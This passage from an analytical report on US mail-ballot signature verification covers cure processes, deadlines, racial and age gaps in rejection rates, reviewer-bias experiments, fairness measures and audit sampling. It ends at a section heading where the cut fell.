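Suppose 95,000 voters have steady signatures that fail a comparison 1% of the time, and 5,000 have unsteady ones that fail 40% of the time. The first comparison flags 950 steady signers and 2,000 unsteady ones. If all of them return a form and the second comparison has the same error rates, about 10 steady signers and 800 unsteady ones fail again. The share of genuine signatures wrongly rejected rises from about 3% in the first comparison to 27% in the second, because most voters who reach the second have unsteady signatures.

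The Center for Civic Design notes that blind people, people whose dexterity has declined with age and people who communicate through digital assistive technology often can't produce a consistent signature. Comparing the signature on the cure form with the one on the envelope at least avoids relying on an old signature on file. If an office compares the cure form with the signature on file instead, a voter who has changed their surname may fail every time.

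The survey in the 2023 study suggests that some attempted cures fail. All respondents were people whose ballots counties had rejected over signatures in November 2022, yet slightly under half said they had completed the cure process. These voters' forms may have arrived late or failed the second comparison, or the voters may have misremembered. The proportion is unreliable because only 111 people responded, a rate of 3.9%.

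Other kinds of proof avoid relying on handwriting, but each has its own weakness.

| Proof | Main advantage | Genuine voters who may fail | How an impostor might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another matching signature | Needs no documents or technology | People whose signatures vary | Sign the same way twice |
| Copy of an identity document | Independent of handwriting | People with no document or no way to copy it | Obtain the voter's document |
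| Sworn statement | Quick, with a legal penalty for lying | People who can't get or return the form in time | Lie under oath |
| Reply by text message | Fast, even close to the deadline | People with no mobile phone or an outdated number on file | Use the voter's phone |

An identity document is the strongest evidence against an impostor, but requiring one could exclude many genuine voters. Allard and colleagues cite a Texas study in which extra identification rules for mail ballots raised rejections. Those rules applied to everyone who voted by mail, so the study doesn't show what would happen if only flagged voters needed identification.

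Hawaii accepts a sworn statement. Kamalo signed one in person, and another Maui voter emailed one. A sworn statement avoids the flaw in Washington's form only if officials don't compare the signature on it with anything.

A text reply shows only that someone has the phone. The reply is better evidence if the number was on file before the ballot arrived, because an impostor could write a new number on the envelope. The 2023 study lists curing by text as one of the methods Washington should examine, so there are no results from the state yet.

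The simplest solution is to let voters choose any one of these methods. An impostor could then choose the easiest, but would still have to intercept and answer the notice, which few are likely to attempt. Requiring two methods would protect better against impostors but would again exclude some genuine voters.

### Deadlines and unanswered notices

A deadline is long enough only if the notice and the reply can both arrive before it. Suppose a ballot arrives on election day, a Tuesday, and the county flags it and mails a letter on Wednesday. If the mail takes three days each way and the voter replies on Monday, the form arrives on Thursday, nine days after the election. Washington voters have until the county certifies the result, 21 days after a general election, which is long enough. Florida's two-day limit is too short, as were the five business days that Arizona allowed for mismatches in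 2020. States with short deadlines need to contact voters by phone, email or text and accept replies the same way.

If a voter doesn't respond, the canvassing board decides whether to count the ballot. About a quarter of the Washington counties interviewed said their board takes recommendations from permanent election staff. The board should rely on the signatures and any other evidence, and not treat silence as a sign of forgery.

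The office can also try to keep voters from being flagged again. After the 2022 general election, Washington counties sent about 34,000 letters inviting voters to update their signatures, and some of the forms had space for three samples. One voter who had changed her name after marriage said her ballot was challenged almost every time. Updated samples might help her, but researchers have not yet measured whether the letters reduce later flags.

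### Close races in Nevada and Hawaii

Nevada counties rejected roughly 9,000 mail ballots in November 2024. That was too few to change the presidential result in the state, which Donald Trump won by 46,000 votes, but several legislative seats in Clark County were decided by a few hundred votes.

Sondra Cosgrove of Vote Nevada told McAvoy and Alexander that the problem seemed to be getting worse. The rejection total can't show whether the cure process has gotten worse, because that total doesn't include the ballots that voters cured.

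In 2024, the losing candidate in a Maui council race decided by 97 votes challenged the result, alleging that the clerk had wrongly rejected hundreds of ballots over signatures. Six voters gave statements that nothing was wrong with their signatures. Hawaii's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result and found that the clerk had given reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to cure. That finding doesn't show how many of the voters received the notice in time.

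### Mississippi's deleted rule

Pittman (2020) reported in *Mississippi Voters Now Allowed to ‘Cure’ Absentee Ballots With Signature Mismatches* that Mississippi adopted a cure process for mismatched signatures in October 2020 after civil rights groups sued. The groups dropped their suit in return, so no court order required the state to keep the process. Pittman's report conflicts with the Stanford-MIT project's account that the state discarded such ballots without notice in the November election.

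*Confusion over Mississippi mail ballot curing rule puts votes at risk* (Saksa, 2026) reports that the office of Secretary of State Michael Watson deleted the state's process for curing mail ballots through a temporary rule in August 2026. The old text stayed on the office's website. After the November election, with a US Senate race nearly tied, civil rights groups were still directing voters to the deleted process. Watson's spokesperson confirmed on November 6 that voters had no way to cure a mail ballot.

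Four days later, Watson himself posted directions to the old process and removed them within 30 minutes, as Hausmann (2026) reported in *Mississippi’s top election official posts, then deletes, incorrect information*. Only voters who had cast a provisional ballot in person because they had no photo identification could still cure their ballots, and their deadline was that same day.

Both reports come from Democracy Docket, a news site whose founder, Marc Elias, chairs a law firm that was working for the Democratic candidate's campaign. The spokesperson confirmed the repeal, so that part is hard to dispute. Neither report gives the number of mail ballots rejected for mismatches, so the effect on the Senate race is unknown. An office that repeals a cure rule should at least replace the published text the same day and tell the groups that contact voters.

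### North Carolina's provisional figures

North Carolina doesn't compare signatures, but in 2026 it changed how counties handle absentee ballots when ballots were already going out to voters. The State Board of Elections voted 3–2 along party lines for the changes on September 4, according to ABC11's *NC State Board of Elections approves changes* (2026). One change made counties reject a ballot if the voter had not sealed the inner envelope. In October a federal judge allowed the state to enforce that rule, as Pelkey (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Lets NC Reject Mail-in Ballots With Unsealed Inner Envelopes*.

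By October 24, ten days before the election, North Carolina counties had flagged 5.85% of the mail ballots they had received. Voters had cured 742 ballots, and another 3,672 were at risk. Hausmann (2026), in *North Carolina ballot rejection rate up to 6%*, takes these figures from an analysis of state data by the advocacy group Common Cause North Carolina. The counts are provisional, so 5.85% is not a final rejection rate, despite the headline.

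About 67% of the flagged ballots were "spoiled", meaning that a cure form could not fix them and the voter had to complete a new ballot or vote in person. A form could fix the other 1,460 or so, and voters had already fixed about half of those. In Wake County, problems with the inner envelope caused 53% of rejections. An election official there had seen some voters submit four or five ballots, so the number of voters affected was probably smaller than the number of flagged ballots.

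A replacement ballot had to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day, so a voter who learned of the problem in the last few days could hardly rely on the mail. De la Canal (2026), in *Hundreds of North Carolina ballots disqualified because of unsealed inner envelopes*, reported a week before the election that hundreds of ballots had not counted. Some of those voters may have successfully voted again, so a final count would have to match each spoiled ballot with any later vote by the same person.

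### Objections

Nevada would have to wait for late-arriving ballots even with no cure process, because it accepts ballots postmarked by election day until 5 p.m. the following Saturday. Cure is therefore only one reason for a late count, though some object that curing ballots after election day delays the result and feeds suspicion. Two days after the 2022 election, Trump claimed that Nevada wanted "more time to cheat", as Neugeboren (2026) recalls in *What to know about Nevada accepting mail ballots after Election Day*. The US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that states may count ballots that arrive after election day, according to Sherman, in *Nevada lawmakers react to Supreme Court decision on mailed ballots*.

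Flagged ballots are also few (1.5% of Washington's ballots in November 2024), so most races would not have to wait for them. In a very close race, counting the valid votes among them requires waiting. An election office can reduce suspicion by publishing daily counts of the flagged ballots that remain and the voters who have cured theirs.

Critics also worry that parties help only their own supporters. Where campaigns can obtain lists of flagged voters, the better-funded campaign may get more of its supporters' ballots counted. If campaigns were banned from helping, some voters' ballots would go uncounted, so it would be better for the election office to contact every flagged voter promptly. Nonpartisan groups could help too, but most of those the Washington researchers spoke to had other priorities, and many were cautious because of the political climate. The researchers also found that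 rejection rates were, if anything, slightly higher in counties with closer presidential races. The relationship was very weak, but it gives no reason to rely on campaigns to reach voters the office has not contacted.

The third objection is that the process takes staff time. If each notice and its follow-up take 15 minutes, each vote saved would take about 35 minutes of work at the response rate in Washington's 2024 general election. That is modest for one ballot, but the burden is uneven. Large Washington counties have between 9 and 74 permanent election staff, while many small ones have only one or a few. State funding or a shared call centre could help small counties during the busiest week.

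### What to track

An office needs four measurements to find out where its process loses voters.

- Time to notice: record when the ballot arrives, when staff flag it and when each notice goes out. The median can hide a slow minority, so the office should also report the slowest tenth and the share of notices sent after election day.
- Share reached: count the voters who answered a call, replied to a message or returned a form. A letter that doesn't come back may still have gone unread, so "sent" and "reached" need separate totals.
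- Share cured: separate missing signatures from mismatches, and acceptances on second review from cures by voters. The office should also count forms that arrived late or that staff refused, and label all figures as provisional until certification.
- Reasons for not curing: contact a random sample of the voters who didn't respond, by phone as well as by post, since few people answer a mailed survey.

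Staff should also ask everyone in that sample whether they signed the envelope themselves. Their answers would help the office estimate how many of its uncured flags were wrong.

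## Measuring and reducing unequal rejection rates

A state's overall rejection rate can be low while some groups of voters have their ballots rejected far more often than others. This gap can arise when officials flag ballots, when voters try to cure them, or at both stages, and the remedy depends on where it arises.

### Where the gap opens

Officials reject a ballot over its signature only if they flag it and it stays uncured, so:

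signature rejection rate = flag rate × (1 − cure rate)

The rejection ratio, which is one group's rejection rate divided by another's, therefore equals the ratio of their flag rates times the ratio of their uncured shares. The table applies this formula to the flag and cure rates that Allard and colleagues report for Washington's August primaries and November general elections from 2020 to 2024. It compares each racial group with White voters, and the youngest voters with the oldest.

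| Group | Flagged | Share of flags cured | Rejected over signatures | Rejection ratio | Part due to flagging | Part due to cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.5% | 60.1% | 0.60% | | | |
| Black | 1.8% | 51.5% | 0.87% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.6% | 1.03% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.7% | 1.08% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Aged 66 or over | 0.7% | 73.4% | 0.19% | | | |
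| Aged 18 to 25 | 5.2% | 46.9% | 2.76% | 15 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

Hispanic voters' rejection rate would have fallen from 1.08% to 0.88% if they had cured at the same rate as White voters, and to 0.74% if counties had flagged their ballots at the same rate. Flagging therefore accounts for more of that gap than curing does, and its share is even larger for young voters. If young voters had cured at the same rate as the oldest voters, their rejection rate would have halved, but it would still have been over seven times that of the oldest voters.

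Some of these cures needed only a second review by staff. On second review, staff accepted 15.2% of flagged ballots from White voters, 15.0% from Black voters, 12.6% from Hispanic voters and 11.5% from Asian voters. White voters then cured 53% of their remaining ballots, while the other three groups cured between 42% and 44% of theirs. So most of the racial difference in cure arises after the county sends the notice. The smaller difference at second review might come from stricter judgement, or from a different mix of problems, since staff can't clear an envelope that has no signature.

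### Inferring race from names and addresses

Washington's voter file contains each voter's date of birth but not their race. Allard and colleagues estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that researchers and courts use often. It starts with census data on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts those probabilities for where the voter lives:

P(race, given surname and place) ∝ P(race, given surname) × P(place, given race)

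The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the method rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. About 94% of people named Rodriguez are Hispanic, so the surname alone is strong evidence of ethnicity. Based on surname alone, someone named Smith has an estimated 71% chance of being White and a 23% chance of being Black. If that person lives in a part of South Seattle with more Black than White residents, the estimates become 38% for White and 60% for Black.

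Allard and colleagues argue that mistakes in classifying individual voters tend to cancel out in the totals. This argument supports the estimated size of each group better than the estimated difference between their rejection rates, because misclassified voters make the groups look more alike. Suppose the true rates are 1.1% for Hispanic voters and 0.5% for White voters. If a tenth of the people classified as Hispanic are really White, and a twentieth of those classified as White are really Hispanic, the measured rates are 1.04% and 0.53%, and the ratio between them falls from 2.2 to just under 2.

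Some voters whose race is misclassified are also more likely to be rejected. A Hispanic woman who takes the surname Miller when she marries will probably count as White, and her new signature is more likely to fail the check. Her rejection would then raise the measured rate for White voters and hide part of the gap. The method also can't estimate rates for Native American voters. However, one advantage of surnames over self-reported race in a study of reviewers' bias is that reviewers see the name.

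### Mismatches compared with late ballots

Hispanic voters might have more ballots flagged because reviewers judge their signatures more harshly, or because of differences between voters, such as age or voting experience. In *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors*, Herndon, Oskooii and Rios try to separate these explanations by comparing signature mismatches with late ballots, which take almost no judgement to identify. They reason that if differences between voters caused the gap, it should be about as wide for late ballots as for mismatches.

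A study of Washington's six November general elections from 2019 to 2024 classified voters by surname. Counties rejected 1.03% of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames for signature mismatches, compared with 0.46% for voters with White surnames. For late ballots, the rates were 0.37% and 0.30%. The ratio of Hispanic to White rejection rates was therefore 2.2 for mismatches and 1.2 for lateness. In nine central Washington counties with large Hispanic populations, the ratios were 3.1 and 1.3. The study concludes that officials' discretion is the main cause of the disparity.

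Earlier work on Florida used similar reasoning. In *Voting by Mail and Ballot Rejection*, Baringer, Herron and Smith (2020) examined 2.6 million mail ballots from the 2018 election and proposed two explanations for rejections, voters' characteristics and officials' discretion. According to Herndon, Oskooii and Rios, they found a significant Hispanic gap in rejections for signature mismatch but none in rejections for lateness.

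One of several weaknesses in the Washington comparison is that it pools elections with very different rates of late ballots. Herndon's dissertation gives separate figures for each election in central Washington, using first names as well as surnames. In single elections the ratio for late ballots ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, always above the pooled figure of 1.3. Pooling lowers the late ratio because late ballots are most common in odd-numbered years, while Hispanic voters cast 65% of their ballots in the two presidential elections, compared with 46% for White voters. If White voters had the same mix of elections as Hispanic voters, the late ratio would be about 1.9 and the mismatch ratio about 3.2. The gap would still be wider for mismatches than for late ballots, but the contrast would be much weaker than in the pooled figures.

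The records also omit cures. A voter can cure a mismatch but not a late ballot, so a lower cure rate among Hispanic voters would widen the gap in mismatch rejections even if reviewers flagged everyone fairly. Allard and colleagues' statewide cure rates suggest that differences in curing account for a factor of about 1.2, which would leave a ratio of 1.8 at the flagging stage.

Unsigned envelopes provide another comparison that involves no judgement of handwriting. In the general elections that Allard and colleagues studied, counties rejected 0.24% of Hispanic voters' ballots and 0.14% of White voters' for missing signatures. That ratio of 1.7 is close to the 1.9 they found for mismatches, so whatever makes Hispanic voters more likely to leave an envelope unsigned and uncured may also explain much of the mismatch gap. The ratios for Asian voters, 1.4 for missing signatures and 1.9 for mismatches,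 fit the bias explanation better.

### How much age explains

If one racial group has more young voters than another, age alone could make the gap between their rejection rates wider for mismatches than for lateness. In Washington's general elections, counties rejected ballots from voters aged 18 to 25 for mismatches 28 times as often as ballots from voters aged 66 or over, but for lateness only about three times as often.

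The next table shows the size of this effect, using Allard and colleagues' rejection rates for general elections and invented age shares for the two groups.

| Age | Share of younger group | Share of older group | Mismatch rejections | Late rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | 20% | 8% | 2.56% | 0.53% |
| 26 to 45 | 45% | 28% | 0.86% | 0.33% |
| 46 to 65 | 25% | 33% | 0.29% | 0.26% |
| 66 or over | 10% | 31% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

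In this example, officials treat people of the same age identically, yet they reject 0.98% of the younger group's ballots for signature mismatches and 0.57% of the older group's. The younger group's rejection rate is 1.7 times the older group's for mismatches and 1.2 times for lateness. This resembles the pattern that Herndon, Oskooii and Rios attribute to bias. Neither their study nor the one by Allard and colleagues adjusts the racial gaps for age.

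Herndon's later work on California gives age more weight. He writes in the abstract of his dissertation that racial gaps in rejection are "largely driven by age", because non-White voters tend to be younger. In the chapter on California's 2022 general election he concludes only that age partly explains them, and he doesn't calculate an age-adjusted gap. His county figures, which also infer race from surname and address, do allow comparisons within age groups. These are the mismatch rejection rates in five large counties:

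| County | White, 18 to 24 | Latino, 18 to 24 | White, 65 or over | Latino, 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.30% | 1.28% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| Orange | 3.93% | 3.50% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Riverside | 3.31% | 3.25% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| San Bernardino | 2.80% | 2.82% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| San Diego | 3.49% | 3.57% | 0.11% | 0.26% |

Among the youngest voters, Latino and White rejection rates are nearly equal, or the Latino rate is slightly lower. In Riverside, where the overall rates were roughly 0.9% for Latino voters and 0.4% for White voters, much of the gap must therefore come from age. Santa Clara is an exception, with a rate of 1.47% for young Latino voters and 0.96% for young White voters.

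Among the oldest voters, Latino voters' rejection rate is about double that of White voters in most of these counties, so age doesn't explain the whole gap. Bias against Latino names is one possible reason, but it would have to affect older voters much more than younger ones. Older Latino and White voters may also differ in how often they vote, or in how long ago they gave the signature on file.

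Some of the effect of age may be due to inexperience with voting by mail, which Herndon did not control for. He cites a Florida study by Cottrell, Herron and Smith, which found that voters aged 18 to 30 had higher rejection rates even after accounting for this experience, and that racial gaps also remained. But a study of Georgia's 2018 election found no significant difference between the youngest and oldest voters in rejections of ballots that arrived on time.

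Language may also contribute. The Washington State Auditor attributed racial gaps partly to language or cultural barriers, but Herndon, Oskooii and Rios object that officials often offer this explanation without good evidence. Allard and colleagues cite a little evidence from California, where an analysis of the 2012 election found higher rejection rates among voters who had asked for ballot materials in a language other than English.

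### Testing reviewers with genuine signatures

Herndon, Oskooii and Rios also ran an experiment to remove differences between voters. In October and November 2022, 1,797 Washington residents judged 24 pairs of signatures online. The same volunteer had signed both signatures in each pair, one in ink and one on a phone screen, so every pair was genuine. The researchers had randomly assigned each volunteer a name to sign. Nine of the names sounded Hispanic and fifteen sounded White, and participants saw the printed name above each pair.

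Participants accepted 55.0% of the pairs with Hispanic names and 60.5% of those with White names. Weighting the sample to resemble Washington's adult citizens reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.1.

Each volunteer signed only one name, however, so the difference may partly reflect whose handwriting ended up in which set. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference between the signers, but with only 24 of them, one set could easily contain more consistent writers by chance. The published 95% confidence interval, 4.6 to 6.3 points, allows for variation among participants but not among signers. If acceptance rates for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error from the choice of signers alone would be:

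15 × √(1/9 + 1/15) ≈ 6 points

That is larger than the measured gap. The Hispanic names were also longer, averaging 14 letters compared with 12 for the White names. A longer or less familiar name may be harder to sign the same way twice, and random assignment can't remove that difference because it comes from the name itself.

The participants were also untrained laypeople, and they were not told to presume that signatures were valid. They rejected about four in ten genuine pairs, far more than election offices do, but they rejected Hispanic-named pairs only 1.14 times as often as White-named ones, compared with 2.2 times in the ballot records. Even if bias caused the participants' whole gap, bias of that relative size would explain only a small part of the gap in the ballot records, although trained staff might be more or less biased.

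Participants' attitudes provide some further evidence. Those who felt more warmly towards White people than towards immigrants accepted fewer signatures with Hispanic names. Everyone judged the same 24 pairs, so handwriting alone doesn't explain why people with different attitudes judged them differently. The same attitude had a weaker, statistically insignificant association with accepting fewer signatures with White names, but the two estimates' margins of error overlap. A similar measure based on feelings towards Hispanic people didn't predict how many signatures participants accepted for either group of names.

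A second experiment, in Herndon's dissertation, avoids the problem with the signers. He asked 787 White undergraduates to judge four pairs of genuine signatures, chosen because they were illegible. For each student, he randomly presented each pair under either a White name or a Black or Latino one. On average, the students accepted the pairs about equally often under either kind of name. But those who rated White people more warmly than other groups were less likely to accept a pair under a minority name.

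This is a cleaner test of names, but it used only four pairs, and the students were not election workers. The students were also told that the signatures came from a petition to expand health care for immigrants, so political attitudes may have affected their judgments. The two experiments make it plausible that some reviewers treat names unequally, but they are weak evidence that trained staff do so on average.

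### Which rates should be equal

Before an office can say whether its check treats groups fairly, it has to decide what should be equal. Three measures are relevant:

- **Equal false rejection rates:** the check refuses the same share of each group's genuine signatures.
- **Equal calibration:** a given score means the same probability that a signature is invalid, whichever group the voter belongs to. For a simple flag, this means that the same share of each group's flags are wrong.
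- **Equal final loss:** the same share of each group's valid ballots goes uncounted after review and cure.

These measures conflict when invalid ballots are more common in one group. Suppose 2 ballots in 1,000 are invalid in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, because the first group has larger households and therefore more mix-ups. A check that flags 1% of valid ballots and 90% of invalid ones in both groups has equal error rates. But 85% of the ballots it flags in the first group are valid, compared with 92% in the second. To raise the first group's share to 92%, the county would have to flag twice as many of that group's valid ballots or catch only half as many of its invalid ones, and neither change would help an honest voter in that group.

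Equal false rejection rates at the flagging stage can also produce unequal final losses if one group cures less often than another.

Final loss is the best main measure for elections because it counts the votes that people actually lose. False rejection rates at each stage help locate the problem. Calibration helps check whether the software's scores can support a common threshold.

An office can't observe the final loss directly, but rejection rates come close because nearly all mail ballots are valid. In general elections, Washington's counties rejected 0.96% of Hispanic voters' ballots and 0.50% of White voters' ballots for signature mismatches. Invalid ballots could explain that gap only if Hispanic voters sent about 460 more of them per 100,000 ballots than White voters did. Wilding estimated that household mix-ups in Florida added about one mismatch per 100,000 ballots.

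Offices should report both the ratio of groups' rejection rates and the difference in percentage points. In central Washington, the ratio of Hispanic to White voters' rejection rates for mismatched signatures fell from 3.5 in 2020 to 3.0 in 2024, but the difference grew from 0.71 to 0.81 percentage points because counties rejected a larger share of both groups' ballots.

### When sending doubtful cases to people widens the gap

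Software is usually more accurate on average when it decides only the cases it is confident about, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the improvement can be very uneven. As the study's models left more cases undecided, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes fell. Even when accuracy rose for every group, it rose most for the groups that started with the highest accuracy.

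The cause is how a model's confidence is distributed within each group. A model may give wrong answers with high confidence for many members of one group, perhaps because it learned a misleading pattern from its training data. Withholding its least confident answers then removes correct answers for that group and leaves the high-confidence mistakes. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by using models trained to have similar accuracy for every group when no answers are withheld.

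They did not test signatures, and election offices send the withheld cases to people, which can create a gap in another way. Suppose two groups each send 100,000 genuine envelopes, and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the envelopes they see. Without software, each group receives 1,000 wrong flags. If the software accepts 40% of the first group's envelopes but only 20% of the second's, reviewers wrongly flag 600 of the first group's remaining 60,000 and 800 of the second's remaining 80,000. Both groups receive fewer wrong flags than before, but the second now receives a third more than the first, even though reviewers make errors at the same rate for both.

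The gap would be wider if reviewers saw the referral as a sign of a mismatch. A county can check for this problem by comparing the share of envelopes its software accepts from each group. It should compare groups by age as well as race, since young voters are the most likely to have a poor or outdated signature on file.

### Comparing remedies

The settlement in *Reyes v. Chilton*, a Washington case, relied on training. Herndon reports that the canvassing boards of several counties had often sent untrained stand-ins to review signatures. In 2023 those counties agreed that board members and their stand-ins would attend training in signature verification and cultural competency before reviewing signatures. The mismatch ratio for central Washington as a whole has not improved yet; it was 2.6 in 2022 and 3.0 in 2024. This comparison is a poor test of the training because the region may include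 counties outside the settlement and presidential elections attract different voters.

**Hiding names** from first reviewers is inexpensive and addresses bias, but it can't reduce the gap by more than the bias contributes, and it would do little to lower rejection rates for young voters. To test whether the printed name contributes to the gap, a county could hide it on a random half of envelopes and compare flag rates for Hispanic and White surnames in each half. If the gap is the same in both halves, the printed name is not causing it.

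**Newer reference signatures** address the largest gap. If they halved the share of young voters' ballots that counties flag, from 5.2% to 2.6%, those voters' rejection rate would fall from 2.76% to 1.38%. Raising young voters' cure rate to that of the oldest voters would reduce it by the same amount. But the gap between age groups could widen if mostly older, settled voters respond to requests for updated signatures, so a county should track who responds.

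**A looser threshold for everyone** lowers rejection rates most in the groups where they are highest. If Washington's counties flagged half as many ballots from each group and cure rates stayed the same, rejection rates would fall to 0.54% for Hispanic voters and 0.30% for White voters. The ratio would still be 1.8, but the gap in percentage points would halve. In California in 2022, the gap in rejection rates between the youngest and oldest White voters was 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles County and 3.8 in Orange County, which rejected far more signatures overall. Differences other than strictness may explain some of that contrast. A looser standard also accepts more invalid ballots.

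**Targeted outreach** addresses unequal rejection rates at the cure stage. Allard and colleagues cite earlier research in which cure efforts did not reduce differences by age or race, perhaps because general reminders help the voters who are easiest to reach. Letters are especially unreliable for reaching people who have moved. In California in 2022, nearly 6% of ballots for voters under 35 were undeliverable, compared with about 1% for those aged 65 or over. Texts and phone calls would avoid that problem if the phone numbers are current.

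*Understanding Trends in Challenged and Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2026) recommends more translation, redesigned envelopes, more drop boxes, and reminders on the boxes to sign. Herndon cites a 2026 study by Morse, Meredith and Stark, in which automatically mailing a replacement ballot was associated with a 25-point rise in the chance that a voter with a defective ballot eventually had their vote counted. Counties can direct extra help to voters who have not replied or who prefer another language, without using race.

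**Different thresholds for different groups** have some support in theory. Under the cost rule, a group that cures less often should have a higher threshold for rejection, because its voters are more likely to lose their votes when wrongly flagged. But the adjustment would be small. If losing a valid vote is ten times as bad as counting an invalid one, Washington's cure rates imply thresholds of 0.80 for White voters and 0.83 for Hispanic voters, and of 0.73 for the oldest voters and 0.84 for the youngest.

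Separate racial thresholds would also carry a serious legal risk. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government rules that classify people by race, and a county would have to guess each voter's race from a name and address. Thresholds based on age might conflict with the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which forbids states to abridge the voting rights of citizens aged 18 or over because of their age. Leaving a known gap alone is legally risky too, since Herndon, Oskooii and Rios argue that unequal rejections may violate the Equal Protection Clause and the Voting Rights Act.

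A safer alternative is to adjust the standard of evidence to the quality of the reference signatures. A reviewer would need stronger evidence to flag a voter whose only reference is an eight-year-old signature from an electronic pad than to flag one with five recent signatures in ink. The same rule would apply to everyone, but it would help young voters most because they tend to have the fewest references.

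## Auditing accepted and rejected cases

Comparing groups' rejection rates can reveal unequal treatment, but not which decisions were wrong. To find the errors, an office has to know who signed each envelope, and it usually learns that only when a flagged voter replies. Washington's flag and cure rates imply that between 2020 and 2024 its counties got a usable answer from the voter for only about 0.7% of all ballots.

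Nobody checks whether accepted signatures were genuine, and a voter who ignores a notice may be a forger or may just be busy. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases later get a known answer. Cures give a lower bound on wrong flags but no information about wrong acceptances. An office that counted every unanswered notice as a correct rejection could improve its apparent accuracy by making cure harder.

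### Ways to find out who signed

The office can start by drawing separate random samples of accepted and rejected ballots. Suppose a county accepts 199,000 ballots and rejects 1,000. A simple random sample of 3,400 ballots would include only about 17 rejections. If the county instead samples 3,000 accepted ballots and 400 rejected ones, it can estimate both error rates and weight them by the size of each group.

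Suppose reviewers would reverse 3 of the 3,000 sampled acceptances and 240 of the 400 sampled rejections. That implies about 199 wrong acceptances and 600 wrong rejections countywide. The reviewers would agree with 99.6% of all the county's decisions even though they thought 60% of the rejections were wrong, so the county should always report the two rates separately.

The re-review should be blind. Reviewers should see accepted and rejected envelopes mixed together, without the earlier decision, the score or unneeded details about the voter. In Washoe County, Nevada, the teams that check signatures by hand have access to the voter's party affiliation, according to the Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Observation Questions* (2026). A blind audit there could test whether seeing party affiliation changes decisions. Showing reviewers some pairs of signatures twice, days apart, would also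 measure how often they reach a different decision on the same pair.

Blind review relies on handwriting, so the office should also ask voters. Its survey of people who did not respond to a notice covers the rejected ballots. For accepted ballots, it can phone a separate random sample of the people recorded as voting and ask only whether they returned a ballot, not how they voted. Someone who didn't vote would probably notice that the office had recorded a ballot in their name. The calls would miss a wife who signed for her husband with his permission, and they come too late to remove a ballot from the count. But they are one of the few ways to find wrong acceptances without judging signatures again.

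The last method is a test set of signature pairs whose writers the office knows. Volunteers can sign envelopes to be compared with their own files, sign for members of their household, and imitate signatures they have practised. The office can run the set through the software before each election and after each update. It can also add copies to reviewers' ordinary queues, since people who know they are being tested may take more care. An office also needs random samples of real cases because the test cases are artificial, even though the right answers for real cases are less certain.

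Washoe County's test of its signature-matching software measures agreement with staff on acceptances, but does not estimate how many genuine signatures the software sends to staff. The county did not use such software in 2020 but now does, and it set the threshold for the November 2026 election at 72 because every tested signature that scored 72 or higher also passed manual review. It describes the amount of test data only as "substantial" and does not give the share of genuine signatures that scored below 72.

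### How many cases to check

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, and for small rates the answer is about:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If 3,000 random cases contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. With 300 cases, the limit is 1%. An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 199 mistakes among 199,000 accepted ballots. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no errors. Random checks of a few thousand envelopes can rule out widespread failure but will hardly ever find a rare forgery.

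Audits of rejected ballots need smaller samples than audits of accepted ones because a much larger share of rejections are likely to be wrong. A sample of 400 rejections estimates that share to within about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 10. A small county can re-examine every rejection.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. The table shows how many cases each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

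| Rate in first group | Rate in second group | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | about 2,300 |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | about 4,700 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |

These numbers are easy to reach for rejection rates, because every ballot already has a recorded outcome, but much harder to reach for error rates, which require someone to re-examine each case. A small county may have to combine several elections to compare its youngest voters with its oldest.

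### Washington's 2022 audit

The largest public audit of ballot signatures covered Washington's 2020 general election. Legislators ordered it because they were concerned about rejection rates and possible differences between counties and groups. The Washington State Auditor excluded late ballots, which counties recorded inconsistently, and used a regression model to account for voters' age, race, education, income and other characteristics.

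The voter's county was the strongest predictor of rejection. Even after those adjustments, ballots in some counties were four to seven times as likely to be rejected as ballots in others. Ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for mismatched signatures as ballots in another county.

The auditors then checked individual decisions in a random sample of 7,257 ballots, drawn from about 3.6 million in the 16 counties that store signature images in the state's election database. The sample included accepted ballots and ballots rejected for a mismatch. The auditors stratified it to include enough minority voters and a mix of urban and rural voters.

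Parascript's SignatureXpert software compared the signature on each envelope with those on file. If the software and the county both accepted a signature, the auditors counted the decision as appropriate without checking the signature. They reviewed every other case, after taking the same State Patrol training as county staff. At least one auditor disagreed with the county on 542 signatures, which the audit called inconclusive. After a third auditor settled any ties, the team disagreed with the county on 201. Two experienced reviewers from the Secretary of State's office examined those and sided with the county on 43, which left 158 disagreements.

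The results, weighted to represent all the ballots in the 16 counties, implied that 98.7% of decisions were appropriate. The auditors also looked for racial or ethnic patterns in the inconclusive cases and found no evidence of bias, but they could not explain why rejection rates differed between groups.

The audit had limited statistical power to detect racial bias. Detecting a difference between disagreement rates of 30% and 40% takes about 350 cases per group, and even two equal groups would have had only 271 of the 542 cases each. The cases were split among several racial groups, so the audit could have missed a moderate bias. It would also have missed any bias that the auditors shared with county staff.

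### Why agreement does not show who was right

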